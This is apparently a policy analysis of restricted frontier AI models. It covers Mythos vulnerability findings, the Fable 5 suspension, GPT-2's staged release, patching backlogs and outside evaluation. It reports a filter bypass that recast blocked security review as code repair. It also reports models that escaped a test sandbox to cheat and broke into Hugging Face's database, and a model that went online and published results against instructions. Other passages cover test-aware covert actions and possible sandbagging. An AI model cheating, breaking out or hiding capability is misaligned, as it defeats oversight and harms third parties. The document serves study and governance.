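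Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when it causes certain kinds of memory error, and usually doesn't check whether anyone could exploit it, so the ratings don't show that the model built 180 working attacks. Most such bugs aren't enough on their own to get past the sandbox and Firefox's other protections. Mozilla's logs showed that the model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a method that had worked for human researchers, but failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

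### What explains the gap

The model version probably doesn't explain the gap between the Firefox and curl results. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quoted Mozilla's statement that it had used an early version. The person who scanned curl in May presumably used the same version as other partners, or a later one, so if anything the weaker version produced the larger number.

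Size explains part of the difference. The scan of curl covered about 178,000 lines of code, and Firefox is many times larger. At curl's rate of one vulnerability per 178,000 lines, a project would need 48 million lines to yield 271 vulnerabilities. But that rate is based on a single vulnerability and could easily be too low by a factor of five, so size may account for much of the difference.

AI tools had also spent longer looking for bugs in curl than in Firefox. Tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had been examining curl for eight to ten months, and a dozen or more of their findings were serious enough for curl to publish as vulnerabilities. Stenberg pointed out that the first tools had easier bugs to find. Firefox had undergone years of automated testing, but Mozilla had begun using capable AI models on it only in February. The Opus 4.6 scan covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112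 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

Mozilla also searched much harder. After the first Opus 4.6 results, its engineers built a scaffold that ran many copies of the model at once, giving each a particular file to examine and having it write a test to trigger any flaw it suspected. Mozilla said the scaffold had already found serious flaws with Opus 4.6 before the switch to Mythos Preview. The curl scan was a single analysis, and its written method mentions rereading the code to confirm each finding but doesn't mention running it.

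Mozilla changed both the model and the scaffold between counting 22 fixes with Opus 4.6 and 271 with Mythos Preview, so the rise does not mean that Mythos Preview was twelve times better. Its engineers say that swapping models in their system is now trivial, so they could run both on the same old copy of Firefox with the same budget. Epoch AI's compilation lacks that comparison.

The two projects may also have counted vulnerabilities differently. A browser runs code from any website a person visits, so Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit almost any memory error with enough effort. The curl team checked whether each report described a real security problem. Some bugs that Mozilla would count as vulnerabilities might be ordinary bugs under curl's rules, although the model reported no memory errors in curl.

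Epoch AI treated curl as perhaps the hardest known test of the model's ability to find flaws, and suggested that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there. This became less convincing when Stenberg (2026) later announced that curl's 14 October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one rated high severity, a rating the curl project had given only twice since 2021. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after May, and Stenberg did not say which tools had found them. But curl probably still contained serious flaws when Mythos Preview scanned it, and a longer search might have found some of them.

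The Firefox result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could find many real flaws in heavily tested software, because Mozilla's staff, not Anthropic's, confirmed and fixed them. The curl result is good evidence that a team already using AI tools well could gain little from one more scan. Anthropic's April announcement prepared readers for the Firefox result but not the curl one. Neither result shows how much better the model was than its competitors.

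### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides much of its computing power, found a way to get Fable to do security work that its filters were supposed to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to senior officials.

On Friday 12 June, the government demanded that Anthropic take both models down. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported two accounts of that day. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to act on an unspecified "national security threat".

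A formal letter from the Commerce Department arrived that evening, barring all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) explained that the government treats giving a foreigner access to a model as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

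Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter did not explain the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already public. The company said that other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any special method.

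Anthropic showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who described the experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones for security problems. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, and used several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that no developer could block without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

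More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the suspension. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not read the paper, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that he found no risk beyond those that other public models also pose.

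Stamos's own account also suggests that the letter went too far about Mythos. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable could demonstrate a flaw, but only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn that demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. If that is right, the evidence about Fable is no reason to think Mythos was ordinary.

### The government's side

Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities. A White House official quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* said the government had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof". The Decoder reported that five other companies had also helped trigger the order.

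The concern is more reasonable than the minor flaws in the demonstration suggest. The difference Stamos described presumably came largely from Fable's safeguards, since the underlying model is the same. A method that gets past those safeguards for a simple task might, with more work, get past them for a serious one. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. In thousands of hours of testing before the launch, the US government, AISI and other groups had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Without Amazon's paper or the NSA's assessment, the public could not tell whether this particular method could have led to one.

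The government may also have had other motives. An anonymous source told Axios that the escalation had less to do with the security risk than with officials' relationship with Anthropic, and that officials were annoyed by what they saw as a "lack of seriousness" in how the company had handled the release. This is weak evidence, but the government and Anthropic were already fighting in court.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. An official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the company considered the problem solved, but the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return the next day. The company had trained a new filter to block requests like Amazon's. The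 filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

The new filter does not show who was right, because Anthropic would have needed to satisfy the government even if the original bypass was harmless. The agencies' objections to the first changes suggest that they were testing the models, not just waiting for a political deal, but they published no results that would let anyone else judge.

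In April, Anthropic had asked the public to accept a restriction on evidence it could not share. In June, the government asked the same of Anthropic, which complained that the decision was not transparent or "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had gained in April from people believing that its model could do things no other could, but in June it needed them to believe that what Fable had done was commonplace. Both claims can be true, because the first was mainly about building exploits with Mythos Preview and the second was about finding minor flaws with Fable. But a reader who distrusts the company's first comparison has reason to be equally careful with the second.

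### What three days of public access made possible

Amazon was a launch member of Project Glasswing and sells access to Anthropic's models, so its researchers might well have tested Fable even without a public release. The release mattered more for people with no connection to Anthropic. On the first day, they found the filters so strict that security professionals joked about them. Reports on how well the filters resisted attack would not have shown how often they interfered with ordinary work.

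Public access also made the argument about danger more specific. In April, sceptics had wondered in general terms whether Mythos Preview was overhyped. In June, Stamos could list tasks Fable would not do, such as finding all the security flaws in the Linux kernel, and the signatories could name public models that they thought could match what Amazon had shown. Anyone with access to those models could test that part of their claim.

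Outsiders could not test the other part while Fable 5 was offline, and Anthropic added the new filter before the model returned. Anyone outside who repeats Amazon's experiment today can test GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model on the same kind of code, but not the version of Fable 5 that alarmed the government.

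## How long a restriction protects, and against what

Under the break-even rule, a developer should restrict a model only if doing so prevents enough harm. How much it prevents depends on how long attackers have to wait for a comparable model and on what defenders get done in the meantime. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 ended in November 2019, so we can study the whole case.

### GPT-2's nine months

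In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four sizes and said it would discuss this strategy again in six months. In May it switched to what it called staged release, a plan to publish the models from smallest to largest and leave time after each one to study the effects. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI held back the larger models out of concern that people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media.

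At each stage OpenAI compared the risk of the next model with what other groups could already build. It thought the second size was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train a similar model. By August it had also seen people put the smaller versions to good use, for example in tools that complete code or correct grammar.

| Date in 2019 | Model | Parameters | Published by |
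|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | OpenAI |
| May | GPT-2, second size | 355 million | OpenAI |
| August | GPT-2, third size | 774 million | OpenAI |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen |
| September | Grover, largest version | Similar to the full GPT-2 | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI |
| September | CTRL | 1.6 billion | Salesforce |
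| 5 November | GPT-2, full version | 1.5 billion | OpenAI |

The restriction on GPT-2 stopped providing protection before OpenAI lifted it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had re-created the full model and put the weights online. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They adapted the code for Grover, a model that another team had built to generate fake news, and, like OpenAI, trained their model on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

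The students valued the computing at about $50,000. According to Shevlane, Google supplied the computing free because it wanted researchers to build large models on its chips. The students' model was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 at predicting text, but better than the largest version OpenAI had published by then.

Anyone could download a near-equivalent of the full model 27 weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, but OpenAI withheld the full model for almost eleven more weeks. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the community a complete test case of staged release. One of Shevlane's interviewees, identified as Cameron, admitted that the number of similar models in circulation had contributed to the final decision.

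The delay might have been even shorter. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent around 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing, also free from Google. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, told him more about how people might misuse GPT-2 but did not fully convince him.

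A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. The researcher thought that publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he wanted AI researchers to get used to being cautious before anyone built something more dangerous. Leahy did not want to be the first to undermine that effort.

Leahy's model was much weaker than he had believed, so publishing it might not have ended OpenAI's lead. But several other groups had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model by OpenAI's August announcement. The lead lasted six months partly because people who could have ended it chose to wait.

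Others cooperated only loosely. The Grover team withheld its largest model from the public until September, but when researchers emailed the lead author, he looked up their names on Google and then sent them the model.

### Harmless, or delayed in time?

OpenAI divided potential attackers into three groups by skill and resources. The forum users who had discussed misusing GPT-2 were in the least skilled group. In the second group, people with moderate programming skills had built ways to run GPT-2 through Reddit and Discord. Someone could use these for spam, but OpenAI thought a complete malicious product would be slow to build. The third group includes state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI could see very little of this group's activity, but it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

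By August, OpenAI had found no attempts to use GPT-2 maliciously, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written any code to do so.

OpenAI's research partners found that GPT-2 could be misused. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on extremist writing and got synthetic propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported in August that when Cornell University researchers asked people to judge news articles, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. OpenAI was therefore largely right about what the model could do, but whether anyone would use it that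 way was much less certain.

We would expect to see little misuse whether GPT-2 was never very dangerous or was dangerous and the delay worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had a 95% chance of seeing no misuse between February and August if the model was harmless, and an 80% chance if it was dangerous but withheld. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the model was harmless should be only 54% confident after seeing no misuse.

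The eleven weeks after 22 August are more informative, because anyone could then download a model of about the same quality. If the restriction had been preventing a lot of fake text, some of it might have appeared then. Suppose there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would still see nothing in those weeks if such models were dangerous, and again a 95% chance if they were harmless. Our undecided observer should now be about 65% confident that GPT-2 was harmless, which is still far from certain. Eleven weeks is a short time to build a disinformation operation, and the people most capable of running one were the hardest for OpenAI to observe.

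The restriction also withheld less than the sizes of the models suggest. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the second size of GPT-2 at 6.07 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the third size and 6.91 for the full model. After OpenAI published the third size in August, it was withholding a gain of only 0.19 points, and it gave this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. But Solaiman and colleagues noted that the full model's advantage lay mostly in its best outputs. That advantage would be of almost no use to a spammer who posts everything, but it might help a propagandist who selects the best articles by hand.

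### Did the restriction slow down defenders?

Cohen thought withholding GPT-2 had done harm. He told MIT Technology Review that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools available for detecting their own output. The Grover paper's lead author similarly told Shevlane that the greatest danger was that researchers would be unable to study a large model before an adversary built one.

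OpenAI's final report gives some evidence against this. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It was based on RoBERTa, a smaller language model with a different design that isn't meant for generating text. RoBERTa consistently made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Researchers needed samples of GPT-2's writing to build such a detector, but not the model itself, and OpenAI had published a large set of samples in May.

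However, the samples covered only two methods of choosing each next word. OpenAI later found that text produced by a third method, nucleus sampling, was the hardest to detect, and that a detector trained on such text also worked well on text from the other methods. Outsiders could not produce nucleus samples with the full model. They could produce them with the smaller public versions, but detectors trained on text from small models were worse at detecting text from larger ones.

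Outsiders also could not test what would happen if a spammer trained the full model further for a particular job. When OpenAI tried a version of this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detection method fell from about 84% to 76%. Before November, the only outside institutions that could do such work on the full model were partners such as the University of Texas, which was studying this problem.

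So Cohen was right that the restriction delayed some defensive research, though it is less clear that it delayed defenders more than imitators. It delayed a public replica by about six months. Publishing all four models in February would have given defenders those six months with the models, but spammers would have had the same access, and OpenAI still considered detection a long-term problem after releasing them all.

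### The head start in 2026

Mythos Preview was much harder to copy than GPT-2, which two students could re-create on donated computing power. But Anthropic could not count on other developers to wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

GPT-5.5 did as well as the early version of Mythos Preview on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, though the stronger version that Glasswing members received did better. VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* reported the institute's finding that both companies' models performed well above its earlier trend on a narrow set of cyber tasks. Attackers who wanted to use GPT-5.5 still had to get around its refusals.

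On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Anyone who could get past its filters would have had the abilities of Mythos 5, a stronger model than Mythos Preview. Because of the suspension, however, people had only three days to try before Anthropic strengthened the filters.

Open-weight models present no such obstacle. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models overall. In July, the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. By these estimates, counting from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November.

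GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, appeared in August, near the short end of the estimates.

| Available to | Date | Time since 7 April | What had become available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of OpenAI | 23 April | 16 days | GPT-5.5, with refusals, comparable on some cyber tests |
| Customers of Anthropic | 9 June | 9 weeks | Fable 5, with its strongest cyber abilities blocked |
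| Anyone with enough computing power | August | 4 to 5 months | GLM-5.3, close to Mythos Preview at building exploits |

The head start was therefore short for finding flaws, but lasted at least four months for building exploits without a company watching. The lead in finding flaws may also have been partly illusory, since AISLE's April test had already suggested that older public models could recognise some of the same flaws when shown the right code.

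The restriction did not keep all AI help from attackers in the meantime. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Google confirmed attackers had used a zero-day exploit developed with AI. The article gives no details, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

If the AI Security Institute's range holds for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to approved users in June, an open-weight equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. If the gap stays about the same, a developer that restricts each new model can keep attackers who rely on open weights several months behind the best models, but it can't keep any particular ability from them for much longer than that. Restricting Mythos Preview now does little to stop these attackers, although restricting its successors may still help.

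Anthropic could have given defenders more time. Its own staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before other companies in Glasswing got the model. Partners' agreements also included confidentiality terms, at the partners' request, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic loosened these terms in May so that partners could share findings with companies outside the programme, governments and the public. Until then, a company outside Glasswing may have had to wait to learn about a flaw that affected it.

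### How much defenders patched

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith copied the first figures to a security mailing list in May (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026), and The Decoder (2026) also reported the number of candidate flaws. Anthropic (2026) updated the count in November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
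|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws known to be patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The number of reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

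A steady pace would also mean that maintainers had patched only about 420 of the flaws by the end of August, when GLM-5.3 was already out. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them were probably still open when attackers could first download a comparable model. (GLM-5.3 would not necessarily find the same ones.)

The calculation makes defenders look slower than they are, because not every report describes a real flaw. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports, 1,129 of them without outside review at the maintainers' request. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the number of unverified reports had risen to nearly 5,000 by October. If these are among the 5,087 reports, almost all of those were unchecked.

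The curl project received 45 reports. Daniel Stenberg said in November that he had gone through 34 of them. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the other nine of the 34 were still awaiting a decision. Only about a quarter of the reports that curl had decided on described real vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. Curl is a poor guide to other projects because other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. But if many projects reject reports at a similar rate, the backlog of real flaws is much smaller than 4,458.

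VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, calls the results "a staggering failure". It counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, less than 1%. This comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic has never told them about most of the findings.

The count of 217 is probably also too low. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which gives details only after a waiting period. The larger figure of 629 covers every reported flaw that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as the fixes in the ledger.

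VulnCheck's comparison over time is more worrying. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 4,613 findings but only 15 fixes, and duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, had warned that the longer a flaw stays open, the more likely someone else is to find it first. If that explains most of the duplicates, other people are finding the same flaws without Anthropic's help, and attackers could be among them. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

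Part of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws because it lacked the people to review more. It introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort through the results themselves. Maintainers learn of possible flaws sooner but have to do more of the checking.

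Companies that fixed their own software did better. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. These companies can decide for themselves when to release an update, and they have paid engineers who know the code, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

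HotHardware reports that business customers of Claude Security, a product that then used the less capable Opus 4.7, patched 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These flaws may have been less serious or easier to deal with, but having staff who can fix the code seems to matter more than having the most capable model.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers fixed it, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that billions of devices use the library. Each remains exposed until it gets the new version.

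VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and concluded that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This inference has the same weakness as the argument based on the lack of GPT-2 misuse. Attackers may have ignored the other flaws because they were not worth exploiting, or because maintainers had fixed them in time. The count also leaves out flaws that Anthropic has not made public and any attacks that nobody noticed.

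So the head start was too short for the number of people available to patch open-source software. Keeping Mythos Preview from attackers for another month would have given maintainers time for about a hundred more patches, at their pace from May to November. Anthropic could probably have prevented more harm in that month by paying people to check reports and write fixes. But even a few weeks were valuable to Mozilla and other well-staffed companies.

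### Models that never leave the company

A restriction on release can only prevent harm caused by people who would otherwise have had access. Almost all the harm anyone expected from GPT-2 in 2019 was of this kind, because the model did nothing but write text when prompted. The models that companies restrict today can write and run software, and their developers use them every day. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

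In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. To cheat on the test, the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public had never had access to either model in that form, so no restriction on public release could have prevented the intrusion.

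The versions of a model that developers run internally can be more dangerous than the ones they sell. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). When Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during testing, they also lacked the monitoring and filters of the public versions. Testing this way makes sense because filters would hide what a model can do. But it also means that outsiders learn little about the risk inside the company by testing the public product.

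Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies had often gone through little safety testing. He thought missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing might have contributed to recent incidents, but he did not link these problems to a particular incident.

A model could cause harm without being released, and an intrusion during a test is only one example. An employee could misuse a model that has no filters, and Transformer warns that outsiders might gain access to internal models because AI companies' security is weak. A model that helps to build its successor could also introduce research errors that are very hard to detect. A long restriction allows more time for these harms to occur.

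This matters more now that companies are considering keeping models internal for good. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, mostly unnamed. Readers can't check what these sources said about the models, but their number makes it fairly likely that the debate is real.

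Some people Mills spoke to think the best models should stay inside the companies, which could sell products based on them for science or business. Others want the companies to stop training new models. If a model is hard to control even in internal tests, as the sources claimed, keeping it internal doesn't solve that problem. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

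Outsiders have few ways to learn how a company uses a model internally. When Transformer covered the Hugging Face intrusion, only one of three US state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53, was in effect. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular reports on the risks of internal use, but it sets no minimum standard for their contents and lets companies file them privately. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, thought none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed it within weeks. In another case, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and published test results despite instructions to keep them private, and the public found out at least ten weeks later.

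## How a locked model can be checked, and who has been allowed to do it

Some people take a middle position between releasing a model and asking the public to trust its developer, which is to let a few outsiders examine it. They accept a locked model if the examiners don't answer to the developer, can choose their own tests and can publish results the developer dislikes. The restriction still keeps attackers out, and the public no longer has to take the developer's word about what the model can do.

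Whether this works depends on what such checks can prove and which outsiders are allowed to do them. Some checks require no access to the model.

### Checks without the model

One of the cheapest checks is the one Anthropic used in April, when it published hashes of its reports on unpatched flaws so that outsiders could later tell whether it had changed them. (If a document is short enough to guess, its author should add some random characters first, because an outsider could otherwise hash every likely text until one matched.)

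Under Anthropic's 135-day limit, the documents for flaws it had reported by 7 April were due by 20 August at the latest, so a sceptic can now count how many of those hashes have a matching document. The count matters because a company could publish many hashes and later reveal only the documents that turned out well. A developer could also hash its test plan before running the tests, so that outsiders could later check whether it had left out the ones that went badly.

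Outsiders can check more when a model's output can be verified on its own. The best example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a locked model wrote the proof.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced proofs about the quantum theories that describe elementary particles. A group of physicists known as the "shepherds" took on assessing them, and later released the Lean code for one result, on Yang–Mills theory, which describes, among other things, the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI presented the result in its press release as part of a famous unsolved problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. Solving the problem requires a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that its lightest particle has a mass above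 zero (the "mass gap").

The dispute that followed was more about the press release than the code. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an object exists by taking better and better approximations and showing that some of them must approach a limit. This is a weak result, because the proof may reveal very little about the limit. Under Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the prize problem, such a proof does not qualify unless further work establishes the limit's properties. One critic argued that OpenAI's proof was of this kind, and that OpenAI had not separately proved the mass gap or anything comparable. The press release had also claimed results about quantum chromodynamics and "completions of the Standard Model", but the physicists had not yet released anything on those.

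If the critic is right, the proof is valid but the announcement was misleading. Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its premises, but only a person who understands the subject can tell whether it is the theorem described in the press release. Because the code was public, many such people could check. The physicists withheld a 1,147-page explanation of the proof, but within hours other groups were using AI to derive similar explanations from the code.

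A maintainer can also confirm a software flaw without using the model, by running a test case and seeing the program crash, but this doesn't show how often the model fails. This kind of check is also less useful for dangerous models, because a developer can safely publish a mathematical proof but not a working exploit.

### Hiding the questions from the developer

Someone has to run a model to learn how often it succeeds at a task. An evaluator who runs it through the company's interface sends the company the test questions in readable form. The company could then inflate a later version's scores by training it on those questions, or make the model look safer than it is by teaching it to refuse them.

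In the summer of 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried out a way around this problem. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and worked as follows:

1. Google and AVERI both approved the code that would run the test.
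2. Google put the model's weights into a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, and the hardware certified that the enclave was running the approved code.
3. AVERI sent in encrypted questions from the unused reserve of a safety benchmark.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with questions of its own.

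An evaluator who distrusted Google could not have checked everything in the pilot. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Google's own services sign and verify the hardware's certificate, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have to rely partly on Google to rule it out. The model also fitted on a single chip, and the team has yet to extend the method to the clusters that larger models need. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, in 2024, used GPT-2 as a stand-in for a modern model. The extra computing is apparently small, under 5% by NVIDIA's measurements. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

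AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The public therefore learned that the method can work but learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, based on how deep the access goes and how much information evaluators receive. They match these levels to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which does not explain what each standard means in practice.

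| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Standard in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

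By these criteria, Mythos Preview was a candidate for AL3. Anthropic reported a sudden improvement in building exploits and decided against general release because of its test results.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives another reason for deep access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and may behave better as a result. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who could only send questions and read answers would have found only the lower figure, because the experiment required editing the model's written reasoning.

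Reading that reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 6.5% of cases, but the model's written output mentioned this in only 0.8%.

This also affects tests of ability. A model that detects signs of a test might deliberately underperform, so an evaluator who gets a lower score than the developer can't be sure whether the developer exaggerated or the model underperformed. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from that rule, but the o3 experiment is a good argument for it.

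Even with deep access, an audit's reliability depends on what the company tells the evaluators and how much time they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and 46 co-authors, therefore proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how rigorous an audit was. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

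### AISI loses its place

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in the spring, which found a clear improvement in simulated attacks, were probably the best independent check that any restricted model had received. AISI did not get to repeat them on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched for approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, while similar American bodies got access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had the model at launch.

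AISI may have missed several more models later that month. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company had responded when ITPro published its article. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so if the official is right, the American agencies presumably tested that model first.

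The lack of AISI testing before launch probably did more damage for Mythos 5.1 than for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is public, so AISI could test it after launch like any other customer, though only with its safeguards in place. AISI can't test Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic approves it as a user.

US agencies examined Fable 5 in June but published no results, so people outside the government could not use what they learned, even if the American testers were as competent as the British ones. AISI had published its success rates for Mythos Preview and described the limits of its tests, so others could judge how much the results showed. Anthropic does not choose AISI's staff or pay for its work, but this independence was of little use once AISI lost access to the model.

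### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

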